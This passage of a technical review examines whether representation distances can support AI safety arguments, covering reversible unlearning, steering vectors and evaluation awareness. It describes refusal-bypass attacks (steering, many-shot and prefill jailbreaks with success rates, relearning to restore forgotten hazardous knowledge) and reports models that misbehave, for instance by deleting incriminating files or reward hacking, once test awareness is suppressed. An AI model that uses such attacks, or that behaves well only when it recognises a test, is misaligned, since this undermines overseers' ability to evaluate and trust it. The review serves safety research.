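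Measures based on principal component analysis (PCA) keep the original coordinates. PCA similarity is the cosine between the directions in which activations vary most before and after unlearning. PCA shift describes how the average activation moves along the original model's top two directions of variation. The mean PCA distance is the length of that movement, averaged over layers.

Suppose three texts have activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) in a one-layer model. Their main direction of variation is the diagonal (1, 1). Three possible changes give very different scores:

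| Change | CKA | PCA similarity | PCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate every vector by 90° and double its length | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add (10, 10) to every vector | 1 | 1 | 14.1 |
| Move the first two texts to their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last change destroys information. The first two texts now have identical vectors, so nothing computed from those vectors alone can tell the texts apart. If one were an instruction and the other its reversal, the model would have lost the difference between them at this point. Yet all three measures show little change, because the two texts differed only in a direction with little variation. The other two changes are fully reversible, but each produces an extreme score on one of the PCA measures.

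### Reversible forgetting in language models

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used these measures to study whether unlearned language models can recover. Their main experiments applied unlearning to arXiv abstracts and GitHub code in Yi-6B, and to mathematics problems in Qwen2.5-7B. They tested six versions of gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and training on random labels, and later added four more methods, including RMU. Some models received one unlearning request and others up to 100 in succession.

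To test for relearning, the researchers briefly fine-tuned each unlearned model, on no more data than it was meant to forget, and checked whether its accuracy returned. They call forgetting reversible if accuracy on the forget data almost returns to its original level.

A single unlearning request usually caused reversible forgetting. With gradient ascent on Yi-6B, centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two sets of representations are, stayed near 1 at every layer. A hundred requests did more damage, as the results for gradient ascent at three learning rates show. In those results, the arrows run from the unlearned model to the relearned one. Before unlearning, Yi-6B scored 78.9% on the forget data and 65.5% on the retain data.

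| Learning rate | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Mean PCA distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 133.2 → 104.6 |

All three unlearned models had very low accuracy, so accuracy alone was little help in predicting which would recover. The PCA distance was useful for this, because it was more than ten times as large in the model that did not recover as in the other two. Xu and colleagues conclude that high CKA and a small PCA distance indicate reversible forgetting, and that lasting erasure requires a substantial change in representations.

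The first conclusion has reasonable support within this experiment, but the table doesn't show that a large change in representations means knowledge was erased. The model whose representations changed most could no longer do anything well, including tasks it was supposed to keep. General damage explains its large PCA distance better than the removal of particular knowledge does.

The distance at which recovery fails also varies between models. In another run, Yi-6B's representations moved by 31.7, and relearning raised its accuracy from 0% to 78.2%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's moved by a similar 33.9, but its accuracy recovered only to 0.2%. Even within Llama, the method with the larger distance could show more recovery. Relearning raised accuracy to 77.2% after gradient ascent, which had moved the representations by 2.6, but to 43.6% after negative preference optimisation, which had moved them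 by 1.3. A developer therefore can't assume that a distance at which recovery failed for one model or method will be safe for another.

RMU, which trains directly for distance between representations, didn't prevent recovery either. At the middle learning rate, it cut accuracy on the forget data to 22.1% and moved the representations by 10.7. Relearning brought accuracy back to 78.5%, almost exactly its original level.

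### Comparison with a retrained model

Distance from the original model measures how much unlearning changed the model, but not how much it should have changed. A better standard is the retrained reference, a model trained from the start without the data to be forgotten. The evidence here comes from image classifiers, which take less compute to retrain than large language models.

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, tried to remove 100 randomly chosen classes from a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Several unlearning methods came close to the accuracy of a model retrained without those classes. However, every unlearned model's representations were more similar, as measured by CKA, to the original model's than to the retrained model's. The methods also ranked differently when the researchers compared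 representations instead of outputs.

Similarity to the original model's representations doesn't prove that a model still retains knowledge of the forgotten classes. A classifier can learn features for fur from dogs and use them on cats it has never seen. Kim and colleagues recognise that other classes can preserve similar features, so they propose a harder test in which the forgotten classes resemble those in a later task. Successful unlearning should then change the relevant features more.

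Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, repeated the 100-class experiment and measured how much retraining changes the representations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the retrained classifier's CKA with the original was 86 on images from the forgotten classes. Many unlearning methods scored between 89 and 97, so they changed the representations less than retraining did. Lee and colleagues' own method, which trains several layers to mix forgotten images with retained ones, changed the representations far more than retraining did, with a score of 39.

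Lee and colleagues treat a lower CKA as better. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of nine measures, one of which is 100 minus the CKA with the original model. The retrained model would score about 57 by that formula, below four of the ten unlearning methods and well below their own method, which scores 86. The retrained model is the ideal result that unlearning methods try to imitate, so a score that ranks it below them rewards too much change. The lowest CKA, 3, came from a classifier trained on random labels, whose accuracy on the classes it should have kept was below 10%.

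Another of their measures estimates how much information about the forgotten labels remains in the last layers, on a scale where the retrained model scores 0 and the original scores 1. Their method scored 0.05. The same classifier can therefore nearly match retraining on one measure of its representations and overshoot it on another.

### Retrained models also differ from each other

Retrained reference models can differ in their representations even when their outputs are similar, because training involves random choices. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, measured this variation by training ten ResNet-18 classifiers without one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. On images from the missing class, the average CKA between retrained models was 0.80, with a reference range of 0.78 to 0.84. A developer who required a CKA of 1 with one particular retrained model would therefore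 reject other properly retrained models.

Yong and colleagues use a fairer test, which flags an unlearned model if its similarity to the retrained models falls outside the variation among them. SSD, a method that weakens the weights most important to the forgotten class, had 0% accuracy on that class, but its CKA with the retrained models was 0.60, barely higher than the original model's 0.58. SCRUB, which trains the model to disagree with the original on the forget data, also had 0% accuracy, but its CKA was 0.52, so it was farther from the retrained models than the original was. All seven methods fell outside the retrained models' range on this measure.

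Yong and colleagues treat a result outside the range as evidence of a mismatch with retraining, but they don't treat a result inside it as proof of forgetting. They are right to be cautious, because CKA can stay high after an important distinction disappears. A mismatch doesn't prove that knowledge remains either, because unlearning may have damaged the representations in some other way.

In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) used unlearning to remove 3,000 images from models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Their score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how closely a model's accuracy matches the retrained model's on forgotten, retained and new images. One method raised a Swin-Tiny model's score from 0.67 to 0.98. Yet layer-by-layer CKA showed that successful unlearning didn't necessarily make a model's representations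 more similar to the retrained model's. The early layers of the original, unlearned and retrained models were very similar, probably in part because of their shared pretraining, and most differences appeared in the later layers.

Even an exact match with the retrained reference might not satisfy a safety requirement. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the retrained transformers still classified about 70% of the removed CIFAR-100 images correctly, because they had learned the same classes from other images. That is fine for privacy, where the aim is to remove the influence of particular data, but if the aim is to remove a dangerous ability, a model could still learn it from the remaining data. For example, a language model trained without a set of papers on a pathogen might infer some of their content from ordinary textbooks. *Forget What Comes Next* instead uses accuracy no better than guessing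 as its target for the hazardous questions in WMDP.

### A large change in behaviour with a small change in CKA

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts both text and images, on harmful text requests, making harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely. The training used no harmful images, but the rate of harmful responses to such images fell from 86% to 1%. The CKA between the model's representations of harmful images before and after training was still 0.95.

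An evaluator who relied on CKA would probably have concluded that the training barely changed how the model handles harmful images. Balaji and colleagues suggest that LLaVA uses the same decision boundary, near its output, for both text and images, so moving that boundary can change the response without changing the representations much. This case was the exception among six combinations of model and training direction. In the other five, a lower CKA went with a larger effect on the kind of input left out of training.

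The fall in harmful responses also doesn't show that LLaVA lost the underlying knowledge. The model often stopped refusing when harmful requests appeared as text inside images. A high CKA was therefore compatible with a large improvement on one test and a serious weakness on another.

### What relearning tests add

When coverage fails, a large distance between a model's new and original activations on dangerous texts doesn't show that the model has lost dangerous knowledge. It shows only that the model now processes those texts differently at the layer tested. To claim that the knowledge is gone, a developer needs evidence about what the model can still do, or could easily do again.

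Relearning tests provide some of that evidence. Xu and colleagues took a version of Yi-6B whose accuracy on the forget data had fallen from 78.9% to 0%. Paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak, five examples from the forget data and 4-bit compression of the weights all left accuracy at 0.03% or below. Fine-tuning worked much better, but how well depended on the data. The amounts below are percentages of the size of the forget set:

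| Amount of data | Trained on forget data | Trained on retain data | Trained on unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Recovery after training on the forget data is the hardest to interpret, because that training can teach the content again. In some runs, relearned models scored higher than the original model, reaching up to 83.8% compared with 78.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning improves the representations, but the models had also just received extra training on the texts used to test them.

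Unrelated data doesn't contain the forgotten texts, so recovery to 65.7% is better evidence that something useful remained in the weights. But what remained may not have been memory of those texts. Heavy unlearning had damaged the model's general abilities, and training on unrelated data may have restored them. A model with good language and programming skills can predict parts of an abstract or program it has never seen. Separating the two explanations would require a control model that never trained on the forget data.

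Yong and colleagues included that control for image classifiers. They fine-tuned each model on five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs (passes through the data) until it recognised at least 90% of test images from that class.

| Model | CKA with retrained models | Successful runs | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.80 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
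| SSD | 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 0 of 3 | Not reached | Not applicable |

Models treated with SSD or with POUR-D, which alters representations directly, relearned the class faster than models that had never seen it, and did better on the other classes. This suggests that unlearning had left something useful in the models. Models treated with SCRUB also relearned the class quickly, but this is much weaker evidence because their accuracy on the other classes was zero, and a classifier can recognise every image of one class by giving all images that label.

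The results also count against using CKA in place of a relearning test, because the two rank the methods differently. POUR-D was slightly closer to the retrained models than SSD was, but relearned the class sooner. Amnesiac, which trains on wrong labels for the forgotten class, was very far from the retrained models but did not relearn the class within the limit, even though it had kept 98% accuracy on the other classes before the test.

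A failure to relearn shows only that the data and amount of training the evaluator tried were not enough. Xu and colleagues found one promising case on Yi-6B with WAGLE, a method that confines unlearning to the most influential weights. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8% on the forget data and from 65.5% to 51.4% on the retain data. Fine-tuning on unrelated data then raised accuracy on the forget data only to 31.5%. But they deliberately excluded the forget data from this test, and in their main experiments, fine-tuning on as little as 10% of it restored performance. Someone with the model's weights and a few relevant documents could fine-tune the model this way.

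## Does adding a steering vector put a model in the state a prompt would?

Unlike unlearning, which changes a model's weights, steering changes only the activations during a run. A developer might steer a model to make its writing more formal, and a safety researcher might do it to find out how the model would behave if it mistook a test for a real situation. This second use works only if the altered activation can stand in for one that a real prompt would produce.

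### Extracting and adding a vector

The usual recipe starts with two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as requests for formal writing, $D_+$, and for casual writing, $D_-$. The developer runs the model on both sets, records the activation $h$ at one layer, often at the last token, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v=\frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x\in D_+}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x\in D_-}h(x)$$

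In later runs, the developer replaces $h$ with $h+\lambda v$ at that layer, usually at every token position. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model the other way.

Suppose activations have two coordinates. The formal prompts give (5, 1) and (7, 3), and the casual ones give (1, 2) and (3, 2). The averages are (6, 2) and (2, 2), so the steering vector is their difference, (4, 0). Adding it to the casual activations gives (5, 2) and (7, 2). These have the same average as the formal activations, but neither matches an activation from a formal prompt.

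The subtraction also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sometimes cheats on programming tasks whose tests are faulty. They built one vector from passages where the model cheats and another from passages where it declines to, comparing each with the rest of the model's reasoning. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35, although the behaviours are opposites. They suggest that the shared part reflects reaching a decision and finishing a turn, since both kinds of passage tend to come just before the model acts. They removed the shared part by scaling both vectors to the same length and subtracting one from the other.

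They also tried a gentler operation than addition, called capping. If $u$ is a steering direction of length 1 and $\tau$ a threshold, capping replaces $h$ with

$$h-\max(0,\;u^\top h-\tau)\,u$$

This leaves an activation alone unless it already extends further than $\tau$ in the direction of cheating.

If adding a steering vector makes a model write formally, that doesn't show that the vector's direction represents formality inside the model, because other directions might have the same effect. It also doesn't show that a prompt could put the model in the same state.

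### No prompt gives exactly the same state

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a prompt almost certainly can't reproduce a steered state exactly. Their main theorem covers difference-of-means vectors built from two sets of at least two prompts each. For any two different prompts, there is zero probability that the steered activation on one equals the ordinary activation on the other. The theorem uses the same assumptions about weights and training as the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues.

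The proof also extends theirs. For prompts $s$ and $s'$ and weights $\theta$, consider the squared distance

$$g(\theta)=\lVert h_\theta(s')-(h_\theta(s)+v_\theta)\rVert^2$$

The steering vector is a sum of activations, so it depends on the weights as smoothly as the activations do. The earlier argument therefore applies as long as $g$ isn't zero for all weights. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which $g$ is nonzero, so with random weights, the steered state almost surely differs from the ordinary one. A model with a limited context window accepts only finitely many prompts, so the probability that the two states match for any pair of prompts is still zero.

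Someone could still force a match by subtracting one prompt's activation from another's and using the difference as the steering vector. The researchers prove that the activations almost surely stop matching at the next token.

The theorem is about exact equality, so even a vector scaled down to a billionth of its length would take the model to a state that no prompt produces, though it would have no noticeable effect on behaviour. A safety argument usually depends on whether some prompt produces a state close enough to the steered one to make the model behave the same way. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work. Their theorem also doesn't cover models that store numbers at reduced precision, although their experiments gave similar results on a 4-bit model.

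### The nearest prompt is usually the original one

The researchers steered three small models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They subtracted a refusal vector on ten harmful requests and added an "evil" persona vector on ten ordinary questions. They then searched for prompts that matched the steered states, using the inversion method of Nikolaou and colleagues, which rebuilds a prompt by finding the matching token at each position in turn.

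The method recovered the prompts from ordinary activations. With steered activations, it always failed at the first token because no token came close to matching. When the researchers had it accept the nearest token at each position instead, it recovered the original prompt exactly in most cases and nearly exactly in the rest.

For example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct normally refuses the request "Write a program that can hack into a secure network". After steering, it began to write one. The prompt rebuilt from the steered activations was the same request, apart from a special token at the end, and the model refused it without steering. An evaluator who interpreted the steered state by its nearest prompt would therefore wrongly predict a refusal.

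The original prompt stayed nearest even when the researchers steered strongly. They take this as a sign that steering causes unnatural shifts, but simple geometry may explain it. Let $h$ be the original activation at some position and $h'$ the activation that a different token would give. At the layer where the vector goes in, the steered activation is closer to $h$ than to $h'$ whenever

$$\lVert h'-h\rVert^2>2\lambda\,v^\top(h'-h)$$

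If the steering vector is at right angles to the difference between the two tokens' activations, the right-hand side is zero, so the original token stays nearest at any steering strength. A refusal vector probably has little to do with which word occupies a position, so adding it would rarely bring the activation closer to another word's. Which prompt is nearest depends mainly on the words the model read, which steering doesn't change.

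### Other ways past a refusal

The inversion method considers only prompts of the same length as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also tried many-shot jailbreaking, which places examples of answered harmful requests (here, up to 64) before the real one. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model refused much less often. But the activations for the request and the answer were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and moved farther away as the number of examples grew.

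If two responses count as equivalent whenever both avoid a refusal, this is a failure of coverage, since the states behind them were far apart. The researchers also conclude that the two methods work by different mechanisms, but distance alone is weak evidence for that. A long series of examples changes much of the later activations, including what the model represents about topic and format, and Euclidean distance counts all of those changes. The part that governs refusal could have moved towards the steered state while the rest moved away. The answers also weren't always equivalent. In one case with 64 examples, the model responded to the hacking request by describing a social media program to promote a secure network.

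The researchers also tested an even simpler attack, which forces the model's reply to begin with "Here". The scores below are the share of 572 harmful requests that each model didn't refuse, as measured by searching the replies for standard refusal phrases.

| Model | No attack | Reply starts with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.161 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| gemma-3-1b-it | 0.477 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
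| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with latent adversarial training | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

Latent adversarial training completely stopped the "Here" attack but gave little protection against steering. The 0.910 result reflects a real weakness in an open model, but it doesn't show that some text prompt would work against a closed one.

The score of 0.000 doesn't show that the model is safe from text attacks, because it comes from one crude attack. The inpainting attack of Hu and colleagues nearly always succeeded against a latent-trained Llama 3 8B. Steering may have exposed a weakness that better prompts could also exploit, and an evaluator has to search for those prompts to find out.

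### Different vectors with similar effects

If many different vectors change behaviour in the same way, success at steering can't show which of them represents the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is always the case. For a small step, the change in the logits is the Jacobian times the step, $Jv$. If the later layers cancel some direction $v_0$, so that $Jv_0=0$, then

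$$J(v+v_0)=Jv+Jv_0=Jv$$

Adding any multiple of $v_0$ gives another vector with the same effect. The argument is sound for small steps, provided $v_0$ has no effect on any of the prompts.

Their experiments are less convincing. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits, including formality and sentiment. For each trait, they compared a difference-of-means vector with the first principal component, the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were about 123° apart (cosine −0.54), but the sentiment scores of the resulting texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations, which Venkatesh and Kurapath count as negligible.

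Two vectors that had no effect on sentiment would also give nearly equal scores. According to the paper, its vectors reliably shift behaviour, but its tables compare steered texts only with each other, so they don't show the size of that shift. Another reason to suspect weak effects is that the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the calculation could equally well have returned the opposite vector, with a cosine of +0.54. If the component strongly affected sentiment, reversing it should have roughly reversed the effect, and the two vectors' scores would then have matched only by luck.

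The vectors did change the models' predictions. Steering Qwen towards formality moved its next-token logits a distance of 43.7. But adding a second vector of the same length, at right angles to the first, moved the logits a further 40.9, so the second vector also had a substantial effect on the output.

Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this further change was 27% to 53% smaller than the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length. Much of that gap follows from geometry. Replacing a vector with another of the same length at right angles to it moves the activation $\sqrt2$ times as far as adding the second vector to the first. The further change should therefore be about 0.71 times the change from replacement, even if all directions matter equally. The ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama, so geometry may not explain all of Llama's results.

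In their main test, the added vectors had a length of only 1, while the steering vector kept its natural length. If a steering vector has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6°, so similar results would be unsurprising.

An experiment from 2024 is better evidence, because the steering clearly worked. It started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in computer code. The model normally refused when asked how to build a bomb, but with the vector it wrote a Python class named "Bomb". An optimiser then searched for more vectors, one at a time, each at right angles to all the previous ones but with the same effect as the first on activations eight layers later. Most of the first 800 or so also produced code, and they worked on other prompts too.

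However, the new vectors weren't equivalent to the original at equal length. The original had a length of 7, while many of the new ones needed a length of about 20. With the ones the experimenter shortened to 7, the model refused as usual.

These vectors can't all have a large component along a single "code" direction. The squared cosines between one direction and any set of vectors at right angles to each other add up to at most 1, so across 800 vectors the typical cosine is at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.035. A vector of length 20 would then typically move the activation by at most about 0.7 along the code direction. Unless such a small push is enough, the vectors must reach the same behaviour by different routes, perhaps including pathways that ordinary text never uses.

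### Following the curve of natural activations

Steering along a straight line can fail to put a model in a state a prompt would produce, because natural activations for related concepts often lie on a curve. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. The path along the circle from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre, far from the activation for any day.

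Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found such a loop in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the model's activations at layer 28 and its output probabilities. They then fitted one smooth curve through the average activations and another through the average outputs.

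One experiment compared two ways of steering by moving the activation from the average for one answer to the average for another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. Both routes have the same endpoints, so any difference in the model's output arises in between. Along the curve, the model's answer changed in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability often jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any single day.

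They measured how unnatural each route was by adding up the distance from the model's output to the nearest point on the curve of natural outputs at each step along the route. They also checked how well distances between activations predicted distances between outputs.

| Task | Unnaturalness, straight line | Unnaturalness, along the curve | Correlation with output distance, straight line | Correlation with output distance, along the curve |
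|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

Steering along the curve was on average 2.8 times as natural by this measure. The correlations for ages also show that Euclidean distance can track behaviour badly when the curve bends back towards itself.

Wurgaft and colleagues then worked in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the natural curve. The solutions lay closer to the curve of natural activations than a straight line did. However, they limited the search to 32 directions in which natural activations vary strongly, which excludes many of the unnatural solutions that an unrestricted search might have found.

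These results show that a steered state can be a good stand-in for a natural one even if, as in the theorem about unreachable states, no prompt produces it exactly. A smooth curve has infinitely many points and a model has finitely many prompts, so almost every point on the curve is a state that no prompt produces, yet the model still behaves naturally there.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar curve for a quantity the model has to infer. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a long list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. They collected activations for means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, and steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700. Straight-line steering was meant to change only the mean, but when it brought the predicted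 mean to 500, it also spread the predictions much too widely, making the model appear less certain. Steering along the curve kept the standard deviation near 100.

The wide spread could be natural. When the list itself switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to 700, the model's predictions also widened, and they took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Steering along the straight line may put the model in a state more like the one it is in just after its evidence changes, which would be a plausible state but not the intended one.

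To find the curve, Wurgaft and colleagues had to know the possible answers and their order, which developers often don't. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, instead trained a network to learn the geometry from the model's outputs, without labelling each prompt. Its paths were 12 times as natural as those of the earlier methods for weekdays and 2.4 times as natural for months, but less natural for letters and ages. None of these studies tested refusal, honesty or beliefs about being tested, and it isn't clear what curve those would lie on.

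### Steering against evaluation awareness

A model might behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test. Evaluators have tried to correct for this by steering the model away from representations of being tested, then counting how often it misbehaves. They hope this rate is closer to the rate in deployment.

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such an experiment with 14 vectors. Ten were directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of short texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" paired with "The following is a real scenario". Anthropic pushed the activations against one vector at a time, at every token position, and discarded garbled transcripts.

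The main test used 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for instance by deleting incriminating files. Without steering, the model mentioned more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Every vector reduced these mentions. The most effective vectors raised misbehaviour to 8–9%, but with most vectors it was 5% or less, and with some it stayed at zero. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

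Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent across 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in a test of financial crime. An earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same vectors. Anthropic takes this as evidence that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random SAE directions of the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced mentions of testing less than the chosen ones did and caused no misbehaviour, so adding a vector of that length doesn't always make the model misbehave. But vectors of equal length can change a model's output by very different amounts, and the random ones may have had a weaker effect overall. A fairer control would also match the size of the change in the model's predictions. The random directions also weren't matched in length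 to the four vectors from pairs of texts, whose lengths varied.

Even a perfectly matched random vector couldn't show that the chosen vector affects only evaluation awareness. The "Fake or suspicious content" direction might also help the model detect fraud, and suppressing it could make the model more gullible about harmful instructions. Anthropic can't rule out that some vectors mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, but thinks this is unlikely because neither the texts nor the SAE labels mention good or bad conduct. In one transcript, the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, which the unsteered model usually does when it misbehaves in such scenarios. The vector may have changed how the model interpreted the situation or impaired its reasoning.

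The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 raises a similar problem. In a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, it reports that steering modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to assist misuse in deployment than its tests indicate. Alternatively, asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would do the same in deployment. Steering also had little effect on awareness of being tested that the model didn't put into words. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same method affected deception and important omissions slightly more than it had for earlier models, though Anthropic still called the effect modest.

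Testing a steered model can show how it would behave in deployment only if the vector removes the model's awareness of the test, including unspoken awareness, and leaves its other abilities and dispositions intact. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test but would misbehave in 20% of the same situations if it believed they were real. If steering removes the awareness in only half of the runs, the evaluator measures a misbehaviour rate of 10%. Suppose another model would never misbehave in deployment, but the vector disrupts its judgement enough to cause misbehaviour in 10% of runs. The evaluator measures the same rate for both models, although their true rates are 20% and zero.

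The evaluator may also be trying to imitate a state that doesn't occur naturally. Many test scenarios contain signs that someone invented them, and steering suppresses the model's usual reaction to those signs without removing them from the prompt. When a deployed model takes its situation to be real, the text it was given is normally more believable. So there may be no natural activation in which the model takes this exact prompt to be real, and the steered activation can't be compared with one that doesn't exist.

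Researchers can check the method on a model whose behaviour in deployment they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. A steering vector made the model act during evaluation as it did in deployment, which shows that the method can work. But the trained habit was simple and harmless, and a tendency to deceive might depend on many more representations.

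Research on other models gives little reason to expect one consistent correction. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that suppressing test awareness made some models safer but made Qwen3 carry out harmful tasks twice as often. The kind of test also matters. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* uses a vector built from the difference between being graded automatically and by a person. In Qwen3.6-27B, this vector affected falsehoods, violent actions and reward hacking. A general "being tested" vector could combine a representation that makes a model more careful with one that makes it more willing to cheat.

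Anthropic has to address evaluation awareness when it argues that its models are safe to deploy. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 discusses it to support the claim that the model can't undermine its own alignment assessment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agrees in its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low, but recommends investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

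If the steered state differs from sincere belief, the measured rate of misbehaviour doesn't estimate or bound the rate in deployment. A rate of zero wouldn't be reassuring, because the model might still recognise the test without mentioning it. A rate well above the rate in good controls would still show that the model's good behaviour depends on something the vector disrupts. Evaluators could then look for realistic prompts that cause the same misbehaviour without steering.

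## How can a distance be tested before a safety argument relies on it?

Results from one model, layer or kind of text often don't hold for another. A developer who wants to rely on a distance therefore has to test it on the same model, layer and kind of text that the safety argument covers, with pairs of texts whose meanings people have already compared.

### A test with paraphrases and reversals

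1. Write down the sense of "same meaning", the layer and token position, the distance measure and the radius. The radius should come from the safety method, such as the size of the perturbation ball used in training. A radius chosen after seeing the results may suit only the texts in the test.
2. Collect texts of the kind the model will handle. For each one, write paraphrases and minimal edits that reverse the meaning. Frias recommends edits to negation, scope, quantity and the strength of words such as "must". If the relevant sense is task status, a reversal is an edit that changes the correct response, for example from refusing to helping.
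3. Match the paraphrases and reversals on word overlap, at both high and low levels, so that differences in wording don't distort the comparison.
4. Measure the distance from each original to its variants. The share of paraphrases inside the radius estimates coverage, and the share of reversals outside it estimates separation.
5. Repeat the test on texts by authors who had no part in the first set, since the repairs in the similarity-gate audit failed on such texts.

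In the following invented example, a developer has ten paraphrases and ten reversals with matched word overlap:

| Invented pairs | Distances from the original |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 1.9, 2.3, 2.7, 3.2, 3.9, 4.8, 6.0 |
| Reversals | 2.1, 2.9, 3.4, 3.6, 4.1, 4.5, 5.2, 5.7, 6.3, 7.4 |

| Radius | Paraphrases inside (coverage) | Reversals outside (separation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
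| 5 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

No radius gives both 100% coverage and 100% separation, because the paraphrase and reversal distances overlap. The radius would have to be at least 6.0 to include the farthest paraphrase, but below 2.1 to exclude the nearest reversal. The highest average of the two rates here is 75%, for example at a radius of 3.2, where coverage is 70% and separation is 80%.

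Summary statistics can look encouraging despite this problem. The average distance is 2.9 for paraphrases and 4.5 for reversals, and a randomly chosen paraphrase is closer than a randomly chosen reversal 78% of the time.

The perfect separation at a radius of 2 is also weak evidence. If 25% of all such reversals were inside the radius, a random sample of ten would miss them all about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are inside, the developer would need to test about 300 independent reversals and find none inside.

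The share of nearby texts that have the same meaning also depends on the mix of texts in deployment. Seven paraphrases and two reversals fall within a radius of 3.2, so that share is 78%. If reversals were nine times as common as paraphrases, it would fall to 28%.

Pairs of texts test only the internal states that some text can produce. They can show that separation fails inside a perturbation ball, but not that it holds throughout the ball. A developer who perturbs activations also needs to use an optimiser to search the ball for activations that change the model's behaviour.

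### Testing measures that compare whole models

Unlearning evaluations compare the representations of two models, so they need a different test. *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposes checking similarity measures against differences in what the models can do. A good measure should respond to changes that affect performance and not to other changes.

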